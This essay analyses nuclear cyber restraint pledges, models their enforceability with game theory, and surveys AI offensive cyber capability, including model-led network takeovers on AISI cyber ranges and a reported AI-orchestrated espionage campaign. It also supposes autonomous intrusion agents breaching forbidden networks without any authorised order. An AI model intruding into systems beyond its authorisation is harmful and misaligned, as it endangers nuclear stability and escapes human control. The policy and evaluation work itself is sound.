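# How AI-enabled vulnerability discovery and autonomous intrusion affect nuclear cyber restraint pledges

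## What would a nuclear cyber restraint pledge forbid, and does one exist?

A nuclear cyber restraint pledge commits a nuclear-armed state not to break into, or not to disrupt, the networks a rival uses to watch for attack and command its nuclear forces. American, Russian and Chinese specialists have worked out several versions in unofficial talks, but as of December 2026 the major nuclear powers have not announced one.

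The case for such a pledge starts with the risk of nuclear use in a crisis. Leaders who find an intruder in their nuclear command networks, and cannot tell what the intruder wants, may conclude that they are about to lose the ability to retaliate and use their weapons while they still can. The main proposals were written mostly with human hackers in mind, but AI systems can now find software flaws and break into test networks with little human help.

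### What the pledge would protect

The US military calls the protected system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as all the information and telecommunications systems that support nuclear operations and decisions about nuclear weapons, including auxiliary systems such as power supplies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists its components as facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people.

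A warning moves through the American system roughly as follows. A satellite detects the heat of a rising missile and radios the data to a ground station. The data then go to a warning centre, where officers compare them with ground radar data and judge whether the attack is real. If they think it is, they bring the president and senior advisers into an emergency conference. A leader who wants to launch before the incoming missiles land may have only minutes to decide, as Shanahan notes, though in other circumstances the choice could take days or weeks.

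An order then travels the other way. The president proves his or her identity with a code and chooses an option. A command post encodes the choice in a short message and sends it by several routes at once, since an attack may already have destroyed some of them. Ordinary radio signals hardly penetrate seawater, so transmitters on land or in aircraft send the message to submarines at very low frequency. A submarine receives it through a long antenna, and the crew checks it against codes held on board before anyone can fire.

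An intruder could do harm almost anywhere along this path without access to a missile, for example by falsifying the picture in the warning centre or cutting the link to the submarine. The path is also only a small part of NC3. By Shanahan's count, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many non-nuclear networks feed into them. Levite and colleagues add that engineers have modified these systems piecemeal for decades, mixing old components with new ones, so that even the few people cleared to study them struggle to understand how they fit together. Because the details are secret, outsiders can only infer how easily someone could break into NC3.

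### Some vocabulary

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend, such as a login page that admits anyone who leaves the password box empty. An *exploit* is a working means of using a vulnerability, such as a short script that submits the empty box, though real exploits usually take far more skill. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, used several zero-days in Microsoft Windows.

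*Secret access* means a concealed foothold in a rival's network, usable for spying now or disruption later. Levite and colleagues recount a case in which Russian operators reportedly got inside Iranian hackers' systems and used the Iranians' tools against organisations in at least 35 countries. An *effect operation* disrupts, alters or destroys something, whereas a spying operation only collects information. For example, the United States has directed "left of launch" (pre-launch) operations at North Korea's missile systems.

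*Entanglement* is the sharing of satellites, links or networks between nuclear and non-nuclear missions. Acton (2018) gives the example of Russia's early-warning radars, which also track objects in space and so could help Russia attack satellites. In a conventional war, the United States might strike those radars only to protect its satellites, and Russia could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Levite and colleagues report that China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, and US officials have described their planned all-service command network as "intertwined" with NC3.

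### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

States have defensive reasons to want access to a rival's NC3. A government with access might learn that an attack is coming, or reassure itself that none is. If the rival raises its nuclear alert level, good intelligence could show whether it plans to attack or only fears being attacked. Levite and colleagues describe these motives and some more aggressive ones. A state might let its intrusion be discovered so that the rival doubts its own weapons, or, in an extreme case, try to stop those weapons from working. In the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Jon Lindsay describes incentives for intelligence in peacetime and for counterforce (attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces) in wartime. Lindsay also stresses that it is very hard to gain remote access to NC3 and control it covertly.

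Spying on a network and disrupting it begin the same way. Levite and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator on this point, "when you are in, you are in." An intruder needs hidden access to the network and a good understanding of how it works, whether the aim is to read its traffic or to stop it at a chosen hour.

Defenders who find a foothold learn little about why the intruder planted it. They may not learn who did it either, since a third country could have planted it and left clues that point elsewhere. Even an honest assurance from the intruder would settle little, because a foothold used only for spying can be turned to sabotage with a single order, and the defenders would see no difference until the sabotage began.

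### Two forms of pledge

The lighter form of the pledge allows spying but bans effect operations, which disrupt, alter or destroy anything in the other state's NC3. Each state gives up the option of blinding or silencing its rival's nuclear forces in wartime without firing at them, but keeps whatever early warning its spies can supply. The pledge is weak because the same foothold can be used for both spying and attack. Intruders may stay where they are, and a state that discovers them has as much cause for alarm as before, even though their presence doesn't violate the pledge.

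The stricter form rules out access altogether, for any purpose. A state that makes this promise gives up the wartime option and also a source of intelligence, though it can still use its satellites, intercepted signals and human agents. In exchange the two sides get a much cleaner line. Any foothold in the protected systems is a breach, and nobody has to guess at the motive. (A narrower idea, which several proposals took up in 2026, would forbid only those attacks that an AI system starts without a human order.)

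Under either form, the parties must decide which systems count, which is hard because nuclear and conventional systems are entangled. A broad definition of NC3 would put ordinary military targets off limits, such as a radar that guides conventional weapons or a satellite that carries everyone's messages, and few generals would accept that. A narrow definition would leave out the power supply or shared satellite link that the nuclear part needs to work. The parties must also decide whether the pledge applies only in peacetime or also in a crisis or war.

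### Two proposals

Levite and colleagues wrote their paper after four years of meetings between a team from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, and Chinese experts brought together by the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They explore a commitment not to intrude into "core" NC3 at all, and offer several ways to define the core. The two governments could agree on a generic description, such as command posts, early-warning systems, weapons and the links between them. Each could instead give the other a list of systems to leave alone, and accept that an accidental intrusion into an unlisted system would not break the pledge. Or they could exchange no list and agree that if one state complains of finding the other in a core system, the intruder must withdraw immediately or explain itself. Any of these commitments could be limited to peacetime.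 The Chinese participants generally welcomed such restraints. The Americans mostly thought them inadvisable or impractical, because they expected China to be the one to start a conflict, did not want to give up a means of limiting its missile forces, and doubted that China would keep its word. The Chinese support should also be discounted somewhat, because the same participants doubted that China could mount an equally effective attack on American NC3, which would mean that China had less to give up by agreeing.

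The second proposal came out of talks between nongovernmental American and Russian experts in 2020 and 2021, convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), NTI's report on the talks, makes six recommendations, the first of which is a broad no-access pledge. The United States and Russia would stay out of each other's NC3 and warning systems in peacetime and in periods of tension, for spying as well as for attack. They would also leave alone the digital systems of delivery vehicles and warheads, and their known suppliers, and would not help anyone else to interfere. NTI suggests that either country could begin with a unilateral "non-targeting pledge". Under a separate recommendation, only officials with authority to order nuclear use could approve operations that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent. NTI also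 wants both countries to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for an attack that severely damages NC3.

The two groups disagree about how much countries would give up under the stricter pledge. NTI holds that spying inside NC3 yields little that would change a decision, so neither country would lose much by stopping. Levite and colleagues consider the same intelligence highly valuable, especially early warning, and see its value as the main reason countries are so tempted to spy. NTI offers its view in a sentence and a footnote, without evidence, and the governments that know what such spying has produced do not discuss it. The Carnegie view looks more plausible for a crisis, when an hour's notice of an attack would be very valuable, but discovering an intruder would also do the most harm then.

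### Where matters stand in late 2026

None of the public agreements between the United States, Russia and China contains either form of pledge. The governments could have a private understanding. Levite and colleagues suggested that senior officials might privately tell each other how seriously they would view interference with NC3, and outsiders could not know whether they had.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Shanahan describes the consensus as nonbinding. People sometimes take the statement for a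 nuclear cyber restraint pledge, but it concerns who decides to launch. A government could honour it fully while its hackers had access to the other side's warning network. Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure in the United States as a separate complaint at the meeting.

Two older promises come closer to a nuclear cyber pledge, but neither covers nuclear networks. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that their countries would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property. Levite and colleagues report later allegations, mostly American, that the promise had lapsed in practice. NTI cites a commitment by the United States and Russia, made through a United Nations expert group, not to attack critical civilian infrastructure, and adds that events in Ukraine have called it into question.

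New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries respect its central limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The treaty did not restrict network intrusions, but its expiry removed a framework to which negotiators might have attached a cyber pledge. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the two-power model can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

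Several diplomatic steps in the second half of 2026 came close to the subject. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 19 November Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points and does not mention cyber operations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and that Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. A day later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said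 that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That extends the Lima idea beyond nuclear weapons, but it still does not cover spying and sabotage in NC3.

The promised dialogue could still include a cyber pledge, and if it does, the negotiators will have to consider AI in a way that the Carnegie and NTI groups did not. They will need to ask whether AI could make vulnerabilities so easy to find that governments refuse to forswear secret access to a rival's NC3, or forswear it and cheat. They will also have to consider autonomous intrusion agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out the steps of a break-in without a person approving each one. Such an agent might enter a forbidden network without an order from anyone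 with the authority to give one, breaching a pledge its government meant to keep. AI might also help with monitoring. Experts on both sides thought a pledge would be almost impossible to check, so the negotiators will need to ask whether defenders using AI could catch intruders often enough for a rival to rely on one.

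## Why would a state keep a promise it could secretly break?

No court could make a nuclear-armed state honour a promise to stay out of a rival's NC3. If the state keeps the promise, it probably does so because it wants the rival to stay out of its NC3 too, and fears that cheating would end the rival's restraint. Whether that fear is enough to prevent cheating depends on how much the state would gain and how likely the rival is to notice.

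A small model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, makes this more exact. Its numbers are invented to illustrate how the parts of the problem interact, and they do not forecast what any government would do.

### The model

Two states have a restraint pledge, and in every period (say, every year) each chooses whether to comply or cheat. While both comply, each gets a benefit c per period, such as a lower risk of panic in a crisis. A state that cheats for one period gets c plus a gain g, perhaps some early warning or a means of sabotage.

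Each state watches its own networks, and an alarm means it has found what looks like an intrusion by the other. Any alarm ends the pledge for good, and both states get a payoff of 0 in every later period.

Even when both governments comply, an alarm goes off with probability f. Defenders may mistake a fault for an intrusion, or find a real intrusion that nobody with authority ordered. Acton adds that malware could spread by accident from non-nuclear operations into nuclear-related systems. The probability f also covers cases where defenders blame the other government for a third country's intrusion or, under the lighter pledge, mistake permitted spying for an attack.

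If one state cheats, the probability of an alarm rises by d, from f to f + d. The weight a state puts on the next period is δ. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period counts 90% as much as the same benefit now.

Let V be the total value of complying, as long as the other state complies too. The state gets c now. With probability 1 − f there is no alarm, and it begins the next period in the same position, which is again worth V. After an alarm it gets nothing more. So

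V = c + δ(1 − f)V

and moving the V terms to one side gives

V = c / (1 − δ(1 − f)).

Now suppose the state cheats for one period and then goes back to complying. It gets c + g at once, but the pledge survives with probability only 1 − f − d. Complying is at least as good if

c + δ(1 − f)V ≥ c + g + δ(1 − f − d)V.

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

g ≤ δ·d·V.

A state complies if the gain from cheating is no larger than the added chance of an alarm multiplied by the future value that an alarm would destroy. The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat in every period, so it is enough to check a single period of cheating.

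### Four cases

Set c = 1 and δ = 0.9. All gains are then in units of one period of mutual restraint.

| Case | f | d | V | Largest gain the pledge survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.3 | 8.47 | 2.29 |
| More alarms without cheating | 0.10 | 0.3 | 5.26 | 1.42 |
| Better detection | 0.02 | 0.6 | 8.47 | 4.58 |
| Both changes | 0.10 | 0.6 | 5.26 | 2.84 |

In the baseline, a state will not cheat for a gain worth up to about two and a quarter periods of restraint. Cheating adds only a 30% chance of an alarm, but that is enough to deter the state because it could lose a future worth more than eight periods of restraint.

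Raising f to 0.10 cuts the limit to 1.42, even though cheating is as risky as before. If nobody cheats, the pledge now lasts 10 periods on average instead of 50. A state that expects the pledge to collapse anyway has less to lose by breaking it. The effect is largest for patient states because they put more weight on later periods. With δ at 0.99, the same rise in f cuts V by almost three quarters.

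Doubling d doubles the limit to 4.58, because future cooperation is worth the same as in the baseline but cheating is twice as likely to end it.

When both rise, the limit is 2.84, which is better than the baseline because doubled detection outweighs the fall in V. Governments then have a stronger reason to comply with the pledge, but it breaks down sooner, after ten periods on average.

AI could change all three quantities. Easier discovery of flaws could change g, autonomous intrusion agents could raise f, and AI-assisted defence could raise d or, by sorting real intrusions from harmless faults, lower f. The result depends on which changes most. With a gain (g) of 2, the pledge holds under baseline conditions. It fails if f rises to 0.10, but holds again if detection (d) also rises to 0.6 (a d of about 0.48 would be enough to restore the baseline limit). If g then rises to 3, the pledge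 fails again, even though d is double its baseline value.

One tool can also increase both f and d, since a more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study cyber deterrence when a defender can raise a false alarm, miss a real attack or blame the wrong attacker. They find that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the attackers are hard to identify. For a pledge between two states, such detections would cause more quarrels over third countries' intrusions, which would raise f, but add little risk for a cheater.

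### Cartels and arms races

Economists studied this problem in cartels, where firms agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not the others' output, so when the price is low, it can't tell whether someone cheated or demand was weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how such a cartel could enforce its own agreement. The firms limit output while the price stays above a trigger level. If it drops below, they compete for several periods and then return to the agreement.

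If the scheme works, no firm cheats, and every price war is set off by weak demand. The firms must still fight these price wars, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. Similarly, if g is below the limit in the pledge model, every alarm is either false or caused by an unauthorized breach, and the states must still act on it.

The comparison with firms is imperfect because they all see the same price, whereas a state that finds an intruder in its NC3 may be the only one that knows. It might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it monitors its networks, in which case the cheater goes unpunished even though the defenders detected the intrusion.

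*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control among the uncertainties that complicate cooperation. In a cyber pledge, these would be missed intrusions, false alarms and unauthorized breaches. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) simulated rivals that respond in kind to each other's arms build-ups and cuts but misread them. They note that such bargaining becomes almost impossible if the bias in the rivals' readings is larger than they assumed.

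Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a similar condition to the one above, in which a state weighs the temptation to arm secretly against the chance of detection and the value of the deal. Their model allows for missed cheating but not false alarms. They conclude that some level of monitoring would support a deal however great the temptation, provided that inspections revealed nothing else of military use. Inspections of NC3 could hardly meet that requirement. In the pledge model, the cheater also collects g before anyone can respond, so even if every act of cheating set off an alarm, the baseline pledge would survive gains only up to about 7.5. Coe and Vaynman also expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military effect, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian products.

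### Forgiving an alarm

The harshest response in the model is to end cooperation for good after any violation. Game theorists call this the grim strategy, and a real government would probably hesitate to use it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating, and then an alarm goes off. With the baseline numbers, it should raise its estimate to 64%. If the false-alarm probability f is 0.10, it should raise its estimate only to 31%, and many officials would want to let the matter pass.

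Overlooking the first alarm weakens the pledge, though. Suppose the states end the pledge only at the second alarm. In the baseline, V rises from 8.47 to 9.77 because one accident no longer ends the pledge. But the largest gain from cheating that a state with a clean record will resist falls from 2.29 to 0.35, because the only consequence of a first alarm is that the next one ends the pledge. After the first alarm, the limit returns to 2.29. A state that could gain 1 by cheating would therefore cheat until the first alarm and comply from then on.

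A temporary suspension, as in the cartel, does less damage. If an alarm suspends the pledge for five periods, the baseline limit is 1.03 and V is 9.31.

The more a pledge requires states to give up, the harsher the punishment needed to enforce it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives the example of a trade treaty in which two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5% tariff cut, but the deepest enforceable cut, 37.19%, requires permanent punishment. By the same logic, a ban on all access to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would need a harsher response than a ban on effect operations alone, because states would give up more, though a cheater would also have fewer excuses.

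Downs and colleagues argued against a "managerial" school, including the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, which held that most treaty violations come from vague rules, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation works better than punishment. That approach is sensible for an unauthorized breach but a poor guide to deliberate cheating. As an example of such cheating, Downs and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty between the world wars. Japan broke the treaty's limits systematically and often secretly. According to a historian they cite, the United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected.

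In laboratory games, forgiving strategies do better. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated games in which partners could each cooperate or defect. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight, and players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The successful strategies did not punish the first defection, and many of them tried to return to cooperation after punishing a later one.

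These errors resemble unauthorized breaches, in which a real intrusion happens against the government's wishes. But players saw every defection, so the experiment had no equivalent of a successful secret intrusion, and they were playing for about $22 each. The result supports some patience with accidents, but it is weak evidence that a nuclear-armed state could safely forgive an intrusion by a rival that might be hiding several more.

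The economist David Pearce, who with Dilip Abreu and Ennio Stacchetti worked out the best possible rules for a cartel, favours a different remedy. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) reproduces his explanation that responding mildly to a wide range of bad signals is generally less efficient, because a wide range separates good behaviour from bad less well. For a pledge, this suggests ignoring weak evidence and responding severely to strong evidence. If a higher standard of proof cut f from 0.10 to 0.02 and d from 0.30 to 0.25, the limit would rise from 1.42 to 1.91 without any forgiveness.

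Forgiving only accidental breaches would be better still. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) found that people cooperated more in games with errors when they could see what the other player had intended. If a state could prove that nobody ordered a breach, that case would no longer count toward f, and d would stay the same. But a government that had ordered the intrusion would also deny ordering it, so the proof would have to be something a cheater could not fake.

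### If the gain comes all at once

In the model, a cheating state gains g each period, but secret access to NC3 may be worth most in a single hour of war. Suppose that access would be worth 200 in a war and the chance of war in a given period is 1%. The expected gain is 2, and the baseline pledge holds. In a crisis the chance might be 10%, which raises the expected gain to 20, far above the limit in any of the four cases. Leaders who expect a war soon will also care less about the pledge's later value, so δ falls as g rises.

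A pledge could therefore hold through quiet years and fail in a crisis, when discovering an intruder is most dangerous. It might still do some good, because access to a well-defended network takes time to build, and a state that stayed out in peacetime may have no access when a crisis comes.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the timing problem in a model of two rival countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. In its main example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to deter it, even though an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence depends crucially on how much time is left to respond. In the model, no finite amount of monitoring will deter a secret advance that puts the cheater decisively ahead at once. The same would apply to sabotage that disabled a rival's NC3 before the rival could act. Detection would help only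 if defenders found the attacker's foothold before it was used.

### If nobody notices

A state may also never learn that its rival cheated. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes how Iran's government missed the malware in its nuclear facilities and blamed faulty parts. If d is only 0.02, the baseline limit falls to 0.15, and almost any gain makes cheating worthwhile.

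The victim can't tell from experience that this is happening. When d is 0.3, ten periods without an alarm are about 39 times as likely if the rival complied throughout as if it cheated throughout, so a quiet decade is good evidence of restraint. When d is 0.02, they are only 1.2 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

A government thinking of secretly breaking its pledge may not know how likely it is to be caught, so its choice depends on how likely it believes detection to be. If it overestimates the defenders, it may stay out of a network where they would never have found it.

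## How well can AI break into networks, and would it work on nuclear systems?

AI systems can find serious flaws in widely used software, and the best of them can take over a well-secured test network without human help. Nobody has published a test on a nuclear system, so whether they could do the same to a rival's NC3 can only be inferred. The published tests also left out isolation from the internet and staff who respond to an intruder, two of the things most likely to protect NC3.

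### Finding flaws in ordinary software

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it had not specifically trained to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers put a program and its source code (the version programmers write and read) on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Many copies of the model ran in parallel on different parts of the program, and another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

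In one search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen less critical problems. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so $20,000 is the fairer figure. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote a working exploit that gave an outsider with no password full control of the machine.

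Taking control of a machine is usually worse than crashing it. The difference could be small in a warning centre, where a well-timed crash would be as effective as a takeover at keeping officers from seeing warning data.

The model could not turn every flaw into an exploit. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to exploit. It also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models, warns against conflating finding flaws with exploiting them.

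The often-quoted 72.4% success rate measures only the exploitation of known flaws. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found in Firefox 147. All of them were in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%) and gained less control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

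The researchers ran the engine on its own, without the protective layers of a complete browser. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, according to the model's system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model). The figure is therefore good evidence of a jump in skill between two models, but it does not measure the chance that Mythos Preview could break into a given browser, let alone a given network.

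A wider test gives a better idea of how often the model succeeds on software not chosen for its known flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. It took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the two earlier models took none. Ten in 7,000 is a low success rate, but each attempt costs little to run.

Newer models do better than older ones on hard targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". The best-protected parts of NC3 probably resemble that category most, if they resemble any of them.

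### Taking over a whole network

A single exploit rarely gets an intruder to the target. The intruder usually has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and privileges, and one failure can end the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure how well AI can carry out such intrusions.

In April 2026 AISI reported on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

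AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with a security firm and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated protection on its computers. AISI did not deliberately include a way through it. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with none of the network's passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone.

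The table adds two intermediate results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and the run counts for Zero Energy from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Test network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
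| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The model's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the network's defences and designing experiments to test them. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

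The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but even a model that fails about 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that. Such a failure rate would matter little to a criminal with many targets, but a great deal to an intruder who has one target and must not alert it.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but nobody was monitoring or responding to its alerts. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. However, Zorz also reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

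AISI cautions that the Zero Energy network is unlike most companies' networks because it is small, has no real users or accumulated old equipment, and does not use cloud services. Unlike Zero Energy, NC3 has a lot of old equipment. But military networks are more likely than companies' networks to run on the owner's own machines and have strict internal divisions, so in those respects Zero Energy may be a better guide to military systems than to ordinary businesses.

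OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI could not rule this out in its preliminary tests of Astra. The Zero Energy result suggests that OpenAI was right to be cautious. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC called the result a major step change.

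### What real attackers have done

The best-known case of AI use in espionage comes from Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

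The group got into only a small number of its targets. Claude's output sometimes included made-up passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to confirm the account, and it had a commercial interest in showing that its model was capable and that the company could catch misuse. But Anthropic could see the group's activity on its own service, and outside analysts could not.

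The AI was not quite an autonomous intrusion agent, because people approved the campaign's main stages. The case also matters for a restraint pledge because, on Anthropic's account, a state's hackers handed most of an espionage operation to a commercial model known to make things up. They evidently thought the errors tolerable. In an attack on NC3, an invented password could cause a failed login that alerts the defenders.

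In October 2026, a US advisory described actors linked to the Chinese government using automated tools. Automation alone does not show that an AI model was choosing the steps, because hackers have long automated parts of their work with ordinary scripts.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Models from four AI companies had reached real systems during safety tests over the summer, mostly by basic means. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Many of the attackers used software written for authorised security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access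 to commercial ones. One such testing package was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks was new. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly thinks the danger comes from flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit at great scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

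So the known attacks are less sophisticated than what the models did on Zero Energy. This may be because most attackers don't have the best models with the safeguards off. It may also be because defenders mainly report the intrusions they catch, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. A government that had used AI to get into a rival's NC3 would try to keep the operation secret, and a victim who found it might stay silent too. The lack of a known case is therefore only weak evidence that no such intrusion has happened.

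### What stands in an AI intruder's way

Isolation is probably the most important barrier, and it poses a particular difficulty for AI. The most sensitive military networks have no direct connection to the internet, whereas every model that attacked Zero Energy started with a connection to the network it was attacking. Isolation can still fail, as it did when Stuxnet reached Iran's isolated enrichment plant, apparently on removable drives.

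In its median run, GPT-6.2 Astra processed 73.1 million tokens (fragments of text and code) as it tried things, read the results and adjusted its plan. A model of its size runs in a data centre. Malicious software inside an isolated network cannot reach that model, so it must either follow instructions written in advance or carry a much smaller, less capable model. Stuxnet followed prewritten instructions, and its developers needed detailed knowledge of the plant to write them. AI could help write better instructions, but it could not watch the results and improvise, which is the skill AISI measured.

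Old and custom-made equipment is a less certain barrier. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a 1970s computer system that passes messages to its nuclear forces. Few attackers today would know such a machine well, and it has few connections through which they could reach it. But old code can still have serious flaws, as the OpenBSD case shows. AI also seems to be making obscurity a weaker protection for specialised devices. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports on flaws that AI found in the embedded software of connected devices, including some relevant to critical infrastructure. The later version of Mythos Preview also took over AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

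However, anyone can buy those devices and take them apart, whereas the software of an early-warning computer is not for sale. In most of the published Mythos tests, the model had the source code. Carlini and colleagues write that it can also work on closed-source programs, whose makers keep the source code private, but an attacker still needs a copy of the finished program. Spies would therefore have to steal a rival's NC3 software, perhaps from the contractor that wrote it, before AI could search it for flaws. AI might help with that theft, since a contractor's office network resembles the networks in the tests much more than an NC3 system does.

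Active defenders would also make a difference, though it is hard to say how much. GPT-6.2 Astra worked inside Zero Energy for most of a day, and GPT-6 Astra for nearly two days, without anyone trying to stop them. Tests with human attackers suggest that some defenders would have noticed and others would not. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which authorised attackers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA got deep into two infrastructure operators' networks. Security staff at only one operator detected and contained the initial intrusion. NC3's defenders are presumably better than the average operator's security staff, but no public measurement confirms this.

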